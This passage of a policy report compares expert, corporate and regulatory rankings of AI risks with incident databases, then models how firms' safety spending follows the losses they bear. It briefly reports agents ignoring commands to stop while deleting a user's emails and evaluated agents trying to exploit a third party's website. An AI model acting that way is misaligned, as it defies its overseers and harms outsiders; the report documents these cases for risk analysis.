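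The researchers then read the risk statements of 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. Legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, took up the most space, followed by competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals. Among wider harms to society, companies most often mentioned misuse by outsiders and failures of privacy or security. The researchers found no mention of environmental damage, job displacement or dangerous capabilities. The largest technology firms tended to attribute societal harms to other people's misuse and seldom acknowledged their own part in them.

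This order differs from the one in the 200-company study partly because the two studies used different categories. The MIT list has no category for lawsuits or lost markets. Its "competitive dynamics" category covers a race that endangers the public, so if a company merely fears losing the race, the 200-company study would count that as a competitive risk and the other study would not count it at all.

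US law requires companies to disclose material risks, those that matter to the company or its investors, so a filing can be legally complete and still omit harm to outsiders. When the energy technology company Baker Hughes warned investors that attackers were using AI to improve their methods, it was presumably most concerned about attacks on itself. The experts who rated the risk of "weapons and cyberattacks" had to consider biological weapons as well. That is the only one of the experts' five most severe risks that more than a fifth of the top 100 companies acknowledge, and many of those companies may mean something much narrower by it.

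British reports show a similar rise in disclosure, but most of it lacks detail. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what Jaworski and Sutton call substantive disclosure, which explains how a harm would arise and gives concrete details of the company's response.

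Competition was the most common risk, appearing in 27.4% of the 2025 reports, followed by cybersecurity at 25.7%. Effects on the workforce (8.5%) and the environment (2.9%) were near the bottom. The model's category labels matched a human reader's only loosely, so small differences between categories mean little. Jaworski and Sutton found only seven reports in the whole collection that disclosed harm AI had already caused.

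### What regulators single out

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous lawmakers consider them. As adopted in 2024, it bans eight practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, the indiscriminate collection of facial images for recognition databases, and most systems that infer emotions at work or school. The next category, high-risk uses, is legal but heavily regulated, and includes credit scoring, hiring and dismissal, school admissions, policing and border control. A bank's software for scoring applicants' creditworthiness is high-risk, while its software for detecting financial fraud is exempt.

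Timing is part of the ranking too. The bans have applied since February 2025, almost three years before the first high-risk duties begin.

A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. The accompanying code of practice lists four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers only developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading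 the control of its developer or user. California's threshold for harm is far lower than the experts', since an accident that killed 60 people would count as substantial on the Delphi scale, two levels below catastrophic.

Financial and consumer regulators also reveal how they rank risks when they decide what to investigate. In its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, the SEC (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the technologies that may affect compliance, fraud prevention and investor protection. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use this term for ordinary AI, according to *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026). The SEC lists cybersecurity and the protection of customer information as a separate priority.

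The previous year's priorities give a better idea of what examiners look for. According to the law firm Dorsey (2025), examiners planned to check whether firms made accurate claims to investors about AI, and whether investment advisers had policies for monitoring the AI they used in fraud detection, money-laundering controls and trading.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, has concentrated instead on children and teenagers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to these young users. Its chairman called protecting children online a top priority.

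The table compares these choices with the expert and company figures from the 200-company study. The last column covers only these two laws and two agencies, and the matches are approximate.

| Risk | Experts' estimate of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | 100 largest companies that acknowledge it | Law or regulator that singles it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | SB 53, AI Act |
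| Competitive dynamics | 53% | 0% | None |
| False information | 52% | 16% | AI Act (labelling duties only) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | SB 53, AI Act, SEC |
| Power centralization | 50% | 0% | None |
| Inequality and unemployment | 47% | 3% | None |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | AI Act, SEC |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | AI Act |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2% | SB 53, AI Act |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% | SEC |
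| Overreliance and unsafe use | 35% | 6% | FTC |

Regulators and companies agree most on discrimination, privacy, fraud and cyberattacks. Some companies may acknowledge a risk because a regulator has singled it out. Companies disclose regulation as a risk in itself, and one of the 50 companies in the US filings study, Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, warned investors that the AI Act might bring "significant penalties". Earlier research reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity risk after the SEC issued guidance.

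SB 53 comes closest to the experts' ranking. It covers weapons and cyberattacks, which overlap with two of their five most severe risks. It also covers models that evade control, which corresponds to misalignment, a risk the experts placed in the middle. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models address similar risks, but its high-risk list does not. Many of the uses on that list raise the risk of discrimination, which the experts also placed in the middle. The rankings differ partly because the experts were estimating total harm, while the high-risk list also protects individual rights, even when no one else notices that a person has lost them.

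The regulators differ over how much harm deserves attention and whom to protect. The Act's high-risk rules are meant to protect even a single applicant from an unfair refusal of credit. SB 53 would not cover such refusals, however many there were, because discrimination is not among its listed dangers. The SEC's priorities are mainly about protecting investors, and the FTC's inquiry is about children who use chatbots. These differences are only weak evidence of what officials fear most, because each body can act only within its legal remit, and biological weapons, for example, fall outside the SEC's.

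None of the four singles out the race between developers or the concentration of power, and no company in the top 100 acknowledges either, though the experts ranked both among the five most severe risks. Competition authorities may deal with some concentration of power under older laws. Job losses get almost as little attention, though Pew found widespread public concern about them. The experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with cost-effective safeguards in place. The AI Act regulates software that helps an employer decide whom to hire or dismiss, but its high-risk list does not cover an employer's decision to replace staff with software.

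## What incident records show about who is harmed

Databases of AI incidents list harms that somebody has reported, so they offer a check on surveys of what people fear from AI and on annual reports, which show what companies are willing to admit. But each database finds and counts incidents differently, and the people who run them warn against using the totals to measure how often harm occurs.

### How the collections work

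Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event under one incident number. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the database accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. By mid-November 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1828.

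The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items. An incident must involve actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm.

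In late November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,400 incidents and hazards. Many entries don't describe actual harm. Recent hazards included a warning from the Pope about military AI and a bank's forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs. The monitor's models classified possible layoffs at the software company SAP as an incident while SAP was still considering them.

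The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Severity is hard to classify even for people. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

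Information about who was harmed is even less complete. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that entries in the AI Incident Database name the harmed or nearly harmed parties, but Ledford's *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025) found no direct way to filter the entries for workers. The OECD's models sort harmed parties into broad groups such as workers, children, businesses and the general public. They labelled both victims of data breaches in South Korea and Brazilian voters who saw political deepfakes as "general public", although many of the South Koreans were presumably customers of the hacked companies. None of the MIT tracker's five classification schemes covers who was harmed.

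### Which harms appear, and who bears them

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC. It removes duplicates and uses a language model to exclude OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, which leaves 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Malicious use, such as scams, disinformation and cyberattacks, accounted for 43% of them, and AI system failures for 13%.

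Deepfakes are a large part of the recent growth in recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

A recent batch of incident records gives a rough idea of who is harmed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. The last column of the table is an approximation based on Atherton's descriptions and the incidents' titles.

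| Theme | Entries | Who mostly bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | People the scammers targeted |
| Political influence | 25 | Voters and the people depicted |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | Deployers such as law firms, their clients, courts |
| Vehicles, robots and physical safety | 18 | Passengers, patients and bystanders |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | People depicted |
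| Other misuse of identity and synthetic media | 12 | People depicted or deceived |
| Chatbots, self-harm and violence | 11 | Users and the people some of them attacked |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Deployers, users and hacking victims |
| Civil rights and automated decisions | 8 | People arrested, monitored or shut out |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | Workers, job applicants and customers |

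The scams, political fakes, sexual images and other misuse of identity make up 76 of the 148 entries, or 51%. Most of their victims were probably third parties who had no dealings with the company whose AI system produced the fake. Li and colleagues (2025), whom Allmendinger and colleagues cite, likewise found that the people harmed in generative AI incidents are often not users of the AI.

Deployers are most clearly harmed when their own work goes wrong. For example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed a bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. Accidents can harm several parties. The robotaxi entries include injured pedestrians, a passenger who got out on light-rail tracks, and an operator whose car was swept away by floodwater.

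When a criminal uses an AI system, there may be no company in the record to hold responsible. Allmendinger and colleagues could not identify a developer or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use.

Researchers found 1,901 incidents involving a company with suitable filings to US financial regulators, and checked whether those filings had mentioned the type of risk involved. The companies never disclosed the risk type in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. When companies did disclose it, they often described only their own losses. In 245 of the 383 system failures where the risk type was disclosed, the relevant passages named only the company as harmed. However, the sample contains few scams, since malicious use made up only 8% of it.

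### Comparing the records with the rankings

**Fraud and disinformation.** The many recorded scams and deepfakes are consistent with the views of corporate leaders and investors, who told Just Capital that disinformation and malicious use were the leading safety threats. The experts in the Delphi study also rated false information among the most severe risks, but they rated fraud well below it. Fraud can be frequent and still receive a modest severity rating because many of the recorded cases were small. One Ontario woman reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast. Company filings seldom reflect the leaders' concern about disinformation. In 62 of 64 incidents of disinformation or surveillance, the filings never disclosed the risk type.

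The largest companies acknowledge discrimination more often than any other AI risk, and Pew found experts and the public equally worried about it. Yet only eight of Atherton's 148 entries concern civil rights and automated decisions, and some of those are about surveillance or data handling. His theme descriptions mention job-applicant scoring and access to social benefits, but not lending. The databases are unlikely to find wrongful loan refusals, so the scarcity of such entries is weak evidence that few occur.

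The public worries far more than experts about AI causing job losses, but incident records can't be used to settle which group is right, because the databases count different things. In August 2024 Ledford searched the 721 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and judged that 57 involved AI's effects on labour. In the OECD monitor he found 600 American incidents since January 2023 whose tags listed workers as affected. Of those, 35% were future threats, compared with 25% of entries in the monitor as a whole. Both methods would miss most of the cuts that British executives described to Yotzov and colleagues, because firms made them by not opening vacancies, which gives journalists no event to report.

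People around the world tend to rank cybersecurity first, and the theme that includes it has 11 of the 148 entries. These databases include a breach of a bank's records only if AI played a part, so that count is a poor measure of the total danger to an applicant's records.

**Loss of control.** The public put this risk near the top of Just Capital's autumn list more often than corporate leaders did, and the Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe. Minor failures of control are on record. An AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta despite her commands to stop. In October 2026, agents being evaluated by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Loss of control is therefore not purely hypothetical, but these incidents don't show how likely a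 large failure is.

Allmendinger and colleagues report only 32 incidents that harmed what they call "more-than-human subjects". Investors and the public may still be right to worry about environmental damage, because incident records can miss a data centre's emissions, which build up gradually and have no single date or victim.

Regulators' priorities only partly match the records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 3% of incidents as prohibited uses under the EU's AI Act and 35% as high-risk, so most recorded incidents fall outside the Act's two strictest categories. These percentages are rough. In the June pilot, four of the eight language models tested initially agreed with the human reviewers on the Act's categories less often than expected by chance, though the model in use at the time was not one of those four.

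### Why some harms leave few entries

All three collections that Allmendinger and colleagues merged draw mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that such reports favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over gradual and widespread harm. Editors' choices also affect what the collections contain. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press, which added a cluster of entries from Kosovo. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he researched and should not be read as measures of how often incidents occur.

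A wrongful loan refusal is unlikely to be entered in an incident database. The applicant may not know that software assessed her, and even if she does, she cannot compare her application with those the bank approved. A journalist might hear of her only after a lawsuit or an official investigation, and the resulting article could cover thousands of applicants but be recorded as one incident.

A single entry in an incident database can cover one victim or thousands. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, together representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 described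 individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all of the apparent increase in cases came from the six entries that did not describe individuals.

The invented figures below show how far counts can depart from harm. Each risk causes $20 million of harm in an average year.

| Risk | Cases a year | Cost of each | Chance that a case becomes its own entry | Expected entries a year |
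|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud against companies | 40 | $500,000 | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| Wrongful loan refusals | 10,000 | $2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Catastrophic failure | 0.01 | $2 billion | Certain | 0.01 |

Ranking these risks by number of entries would give fraud 20 times the weight of wrongful refusals and would probably leave out the catastrophe, which happens once a century on average.

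A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. The Delphi experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added safeguards. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 4.7% a year, so even if the experts are right, any given year has a 95% chance of passing without one. If the true risk were a tenth as large, that chance would be 99.6%. Five years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.25 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the experts' estimate.

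Incident counts also rise when people use AI more. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines the amount of use, the harm per use, and the chance that someone reports the harm. If a robotaxi company drives five times as many miles and halves its accident rate per mile, it will still have 2.5 times as many accidents. They recommend estimating use and harm separately, but companies rarely publish how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That comparison accounts for growing media attention to AI, but the number of news stories is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

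### What counts can settle

A well-documented incident proves that a harm can happen, and often shows how it happened and who suffered. Incident records can therefore correct a ranking that leaves out a risk because people thought it was imaginary. If someone has checked the allegations, the records can also be used to set a minimum for the total harm, as Mengesha and colleagues do. They show that third parties bear many of the recorded harms. The exact share that falls on third parties is less certain, because a deepfake of a politician gets more coverage than a customer's rejected application.

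To rank one risk above another, an analyst also needs to know how likely incidents of each kind are to be recorded. Malicious use outnumbers system failures by about 3.3 to 1 in the merged databases. If a scam or deepfake were four times as likely to be recorded as a system failure, system failures would be more common in reality. The analyst would still have to compare the harm done by a typical case of each.

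Incident counts are more informative when the risks are similarly visible and the amount of use is known. A reader could reasonably compare two robotaxi companies by injuries per mile if both operate in the same city, are covered by the same reporters and publish their mileage. Fraud and wrongful refusals differ too much in visibility to be compared by their counts.

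## Why a firm's spending follows the losses it expects to bear

When a bank spends money to prevent a harm, it pays the full cost but usually gets only part of the benefit. The rest goes to applicants, customers or strangers who would otherwise have suffered. A simple model shows how much this matters and separates it from another problem, which is that the bank may misjudge how likely the harm is.

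### The model

Suppose a bank has to decide how much to spend next year on reducing one risk. Call that spending x. The decision depends on five other quantities:

- H is the total harm to everyone, including the bank, if the event happens.
- p is the probability of the event if the bank spends nothing.
- k is the effectiveness of spending.
- s is the internalised share, the fraction of the harm's total cost that falls on the bank itself through lost custom, fines, damages or reputation.
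- b is the perception factor, the probability the bank assigns to the harm divided by the true probability. If b is below one, the bank underestimates the risk.

In the model, each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so spending x reduces the probability from p to p·e^(−kx). If x is in millions of dollars and k is 4, every $173,000 halves the risk. The first $173,000 removes half of the original expected harm, the next removes a quarter, and the returns keep shrinking.

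The bank chooses x to minimise the sum of its spending and the loss it expects to bear:

x + b·s·H·p·e^(−kx)

An extra dollar of spending saves the bank k·b·s·H·p·e^(−kx) dollars in expected losses. The bank keeps spending until that saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which gives

x = ln(k·b·s·H·p) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k·b·s·H·p is one or less, even the first dollar doesn't pay for itself, and the bank spends nothing. The social optimum is the amount the bank would spend if it knew the true probability and bore every loss, so that b and s were both one.

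This example uses invented figures for two risks. A data leak has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $20 million in total, so the expected harm is $1 million, of which the bank would bear 90%. The bank also refuses 30,000 applicants a year, 5% of them wrongly, and each wrong refusal costs $2,000 in total. The expected harm from these refusals is $3 million, of which the bank bears 10%, mostly as lost profit on loans. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with k = 4.

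| Risk | Internalised share (s) | Perception factor (b) | Bank spends | Social optimum | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 0.9 | 1 | 0.320 | 0.347 | 0.28 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.1 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.621 | 2.50 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.621 | 3.00 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.621 | 1.00 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.448 | 0.621 | 0.50 |

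A well-informed bank spends seven times as much on leaks as on refusals, even though refusals do three times as much harm. This spending matches the bank's own interests, because it expects to lose $900,000 from leaks and only $300,000 from refusals. Those interests also lead it to spend close to the socially optimal amount on leaks.

The bank in the third row underestimates by half how many of its refusals are wrong. This error is easy to make because refused applicants never get to show they would have repaid. Correcting it raises spending from nothing to $46,000 and lowers the expected harm from $3 million to $2.5 million. If the bank stays misinformed but has to bear half of the harm, it spends $275,000 and the expected harm falls to $1 million.

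Information (b) and the internalised share (s) affect spending equally because the formula multiplies them. Doubling either one adds $173,000 to the budget of a bank that already spends something. But accurate information can only raise b to one, and even then a bank that bears a tenth of the harm spends less than a tenth of the optimum. If its share were below about 8%, it would spend nothing on refusals even with perfect information. Information helps more when the share is large. At a share of one half, correcting the same error halves the remaining harm.

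These results depend on the invented shares, and 90% may be too high for leaks. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) notes that cyberattacks also impose costs on outsiders, so firms may rationally invest too little in security. If the bank bore only half the cost of a leak, it would spend $173,000, half the optimum. It would spend more on leaks than on refusals as long as it bore over 30% of the cost of leaks.

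A firm isn't necessarily neglecting safety when its budget is much smaller than the expected harm. In this model, a firm with accurate beliefs never spends more than 37% of the loss it expects to bear, because returns diminish so quickly. The best-known model of security spending, by the accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, similarly implies that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of the expected loss on protecting information (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007).

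### Harms that nobody traces

A firm will be fined, be sued or lose customers over a harm only if someone connects the harm to the firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, says that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose a court would make the bank pay in full for every wrongful refusal that an applicant could prove, but applicants could prove only one in twenty. Damages would then add only five percentage points to the bank's share of the losses.

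The harm may also fall on someone the firm has never dealt with, as in many recorded deepfake incidents. Saeri and colleagues describe the general pattern as a form of moral hazard, in which the people most exposed to a risk are often not those best placed to reduce it.

### Customers who can leave

Customers can make a firm bear the cost of a harm by taking their business elsewhere, but their influence depends on which of them would leave. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed a monopoly that chooses both quality and price. He argued that prices don't reflect how much inframarginal consumers, those who would buy the product even if it were somewhat worse or more expensive, value quality. The firm therefore responds to its marginal customers, who are close to leaving.

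Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers and makes $500 a year from each. Having staff check what its chatbot tells customers about loan terms would cost $20 per customer. The 900 settled customers would each value the checks at $50 a year, and the 100 who are close to leaving would each value them at $10. The checks are worth $46,000 in total and cost $20,000, so the bank should introduce them.

But the bank would lose money by doing so. If it raises its annual fee by $10, everyone stays and it recovers only half the cost. If it raises the fee by $50, it makes an extra $27,000 from the settled customers but loses $50,000 when the other hundred leave. The bank does best without the checks, even though 90% of its customers would pay for them.

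The bank can also make the opposite error. If the customers closest to leaving were the most worried about the chatbot, the bank might spend more on it than the average customer thinks worthwhile. The direction of the error depends on how preferences vary among customers, and Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, argues that earlier versions of the model specified those preferences incompletely. To correct the error, a regulator would need to know how much all customers value quality on average, which Spence calls a difficult informational question. A survey average could help the regulator without affecting the bank, which cares about the customers closest to leaving.

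Spence's argument is even less favourable to refused applicants, because they have no account to close. They can take their future business elsewhere, but the bank has already decided it doesn't want much of that business.

Customers who could leave may also be unable to tell a safe firm from an unsafe one. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model last updated in 2024, clients cannot observe what a firm spends on security. Firms may try to signal their spending to attract clients, but they still spend too little. In the model, a regulator can remedy this by setting a minimum level of security, or consumer protection law can do so by shifting the cost of attacks from clients to firms, which amounts to raising s.

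When users move away from the dominant social media platform, platforms may even respond by showing more harmful content, according to the model in *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026). In the model, platforms show harmful content because it keeps people engaged, and users don't fully account for its effects on them. Both platforms show less of it if fewer users misjudge those effects.

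### Fines and reputation

Damage to its reputation can cost a firm far more than a fine, but the evidence suggests that this depends on whom the firm has harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange announced between 2001 and January 2011. At that time, neither body normally announced an investigation until it had finished and set the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same moment. The fall in the share price therefore reflected both.

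Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases and removed those that did not involve listed companies, those where news had leaked early, and those where something else could have moved the share price. That left 40. They treated any fall in market value beyond the fine and compensation as a reputational loss. On average, this loss was nearly nine times the fine.

The share price fell only when the firm had wronged customers or investors. An announcement that it had harmed people who did not trade with it, for example by failing to prevent money laundering, had no effect on the price. Armour and colleagues explain that customers who learn that a bank has cheated its customers will deal with it on terms that are worse for the bank in future, but have no reason to do so when the victims were strangers.

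Suppose a bank causes $10 million of harm and pays a $1 million fine. If the victims are customers and the bank suffers the average reputational loss, it loses about $10 million in total, so its internalised share is close to one. If the victims are strangers, it loses only the fine, and its share is 0.1. In a column for VoxEU, the same researchers conclude that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

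The factor of nine is an average from a small sample, and the reputational loss did not rise with the size of the fine, so it is not a sound basis for predicting what a particular penalty will cost a firm. The cases also concerned financial misconduct in general rather than AI. The difference between customers and strangers is better supported, since most earlier studies, largely of American firms, found it too. It is unclear whether a refused loan applicant counts as a customer or a stranger. She approached the bank as a customer, but existing borrowers may not see her refusal as a threat to themselves.

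### Firms too poor to pay

A court cannot make a firm pay more than it has, even if it awards full damages. Shavell (1986) analyzes the effects of this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 accident liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because it loses everything in both cases. It will therefore take too little care, and it may also take up activities it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

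In the model above, limited assets cap s. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion catastrophe, and k is still 4. The social optimum is to spend $1.1 million a year on preventing it. A developer with $100 million in assets can pay for at most 5% of the harm, so it spends $347,000. One with $25 million or less spends nothing. This matches Shavell's general result that under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the poorest firms take no care and, above some level of wealth, care increases with assets.

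The shortfall is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less than due care. A firm can then avoid liability entirely by taking due care, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes an accident less likely. If due care in this example means spending the optimal $1.1 million, a developer with about $740 million would choose to take due care, but would spend only about $850,000 under strict liability. The developer with $100 million would still prefer to be negligent.

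Poor firms also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the firm with $30,000 insured itself for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid. If a government made insurance compulsory, the firm's premium would reflect all the harm it is likely to cause, so it would take up a risky activity only if the benefits outweighed that harm. But Shavell shows that compulsory insurance makes the firm suitably careful only if insurers can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured firm takes no care because it bears none of the losses. His other remedies include minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and making parent companies liable for the harm their subsidiaries cause.

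*A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows an exception to Shavell's conclusion. Some sufficiently risk-averse injurers who could not pay in full spend more on care than some who could. This probably applies better to the owner of a small business than to a large company with many shareholders.

A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling provided a good test of the theory. It narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up pollution by an insolvent subsidiary. The ruling changed little in parts of the country where courts already took a narrow view, but it gave parent companies new protection elsewhere. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two kinds of area, using a sample that covered 6,953 parent companies.

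Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also did 15–17% less of the pollution control that involves changing equipment or production processes. Their output and employment did not change noticeably, so the extra waste seems to have come from weaker safeguards rather than more production. The effects were concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as expected from Shavell's argument.

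This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing that a fall in s reduces safety spending, though the firms were polluters rather than users of AI. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a larger figure, a 39% increase in toxic emissions associated with one extra layer of corporate structure. That is weaker evidence of causation, since companies with dangerous operations may add layers because they expect trouble.

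### Objections to the model

The model leaves out moral motives. A manager may want to prevent wrongful refusals because they are unfair, whatever they cost the bank. Suppose she counts each dollar an applicant loses as 20 cents lost by the bank. The effective share for refusals then rises from 0.1 to 0.28, and spending rises from $46,000 to $303,000, so even a weak moral motive can have a large effect. Information about how many refusals are wrong also becomes more valuable, because she would spend only $130,000 if she thought that half as many were wrong.

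Competition and pay may limit how far managers can act on such motives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release to do more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. In the pollution study, the increase came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded them for volatile share prices. This suggests that pay affects how much managers protect strangers, but it doesn't show that conscience has no effect.

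Staff pressure fits into the model more easily, because a company that angers its employees has to persuade or replace them. If wrongful refusals also led to resignations costing the bank $300,000 a year, its expected loss would double and its spending would rise to $219,000. But employees press for what they consider important. The AI practitioners surveyed by Jakesch and colleagues chose fairness more often than the public did, and safety less often. Pressure from such staff might help refused applicants but do less for people more worried about accidents.

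Accommodating every motive this way lets anyone explain any budget afterwards by supposing that conscience, pride or staff morale raised s by the right amount. The model makes testable predictions only if an analyst estimates s from fines, lost business and similar losses before looking at what the firm spends.

Shared defences are a more serious difficulty because the model treats each risk separately. Suppose one investment, such as a better records system, worked equally well against leaks and wrongful refusals. The bank would add the two expected losses and spend $392,000, only $26,000 more than it would have spent on the two risks separately. Because the bank wants to avoid losses from leaks, the expected harm from refusals would fall to $625,000, compared with $2.5 million when it dealt with the risks separately.

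How often this happens depends on the technology. Encryption protects against leaks and does nothing for someone whom the scoring model wrongly turns down.

A developer's safety work also protects every company that uses its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one developer supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety and then negotiates an access fee with each deployer. The deployers can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the deployers money but cost the developer nothing, so the developer benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

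The return on the developer's spending grows with the number of deployers. If there are enough deployers, the developer may spend so much on safety that they spend nothing themselves. But the developer gets only part of the value it creates when it negotiates with deployers, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The deployers would be willing to pay jointly for more safety, but each bargains alone.

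Competition has the opposite effect on the deployers, who generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Each hopes that having fewer accidents will lower its costs and win customers from the others. Tsoy's deployers are competing to avoid losses they bear themselves, so this result is consistent with the warning about rushed releases. His analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents, so deployers who spend more than is best for the industry's profit may still spend too little to protect the public. Tsoy also finds that larger fines for accidents increase safety spending but lower profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

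Firms sometimes spend too much on a widely discussed risk. The model includes this case, because b can be greater than one. If a rival's leak makes the bank think a leak is three times as likely as it is, the bank spends $595,000 on preventing one, when the optimum is $347,000. The waste is fairly small, because the extra money does prevent some leaks.

The overspending does more damage if the bank has a fixed safety budget. Suppose it has $366,000 for both risks, the amount it would spend if it judged both correctly. If it overestimates the chance of a leak by 50%, it spends the whole budget on preventing leaks and nothing on preventing wrongful refusals, even though its view of refusals has not changed.

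## Where companies' AI safety money goes

If companies spend according to the losses they expect to bear, their budgets should favour risks such as data leaks over harms to strangers. Comparing what companies spend on each risk would test this directly, but Just Capital (2025) reported that the top developers and users of AI had not disclosed what they spent on safety.

Companies still disclose little about how they manage AI. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reviewed 1,002 of the largest American companies in August 2026 for disclosures in nine areas, such as board oversight, data protection and effects on jobs. It found none in any area for 498 companies. More companies had a policy on protecting personal data (23%) than on preventing harm, deception or manipulation (10%). That fits the prediction, but a company can write a policy without spending much on safety. The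 nine areas did not include the amount a company spends on safety.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of opinions about how much companies should spend, managers' accounts of which risks their companies work on, and the safety research that developers publish.

### What people think companies should spend

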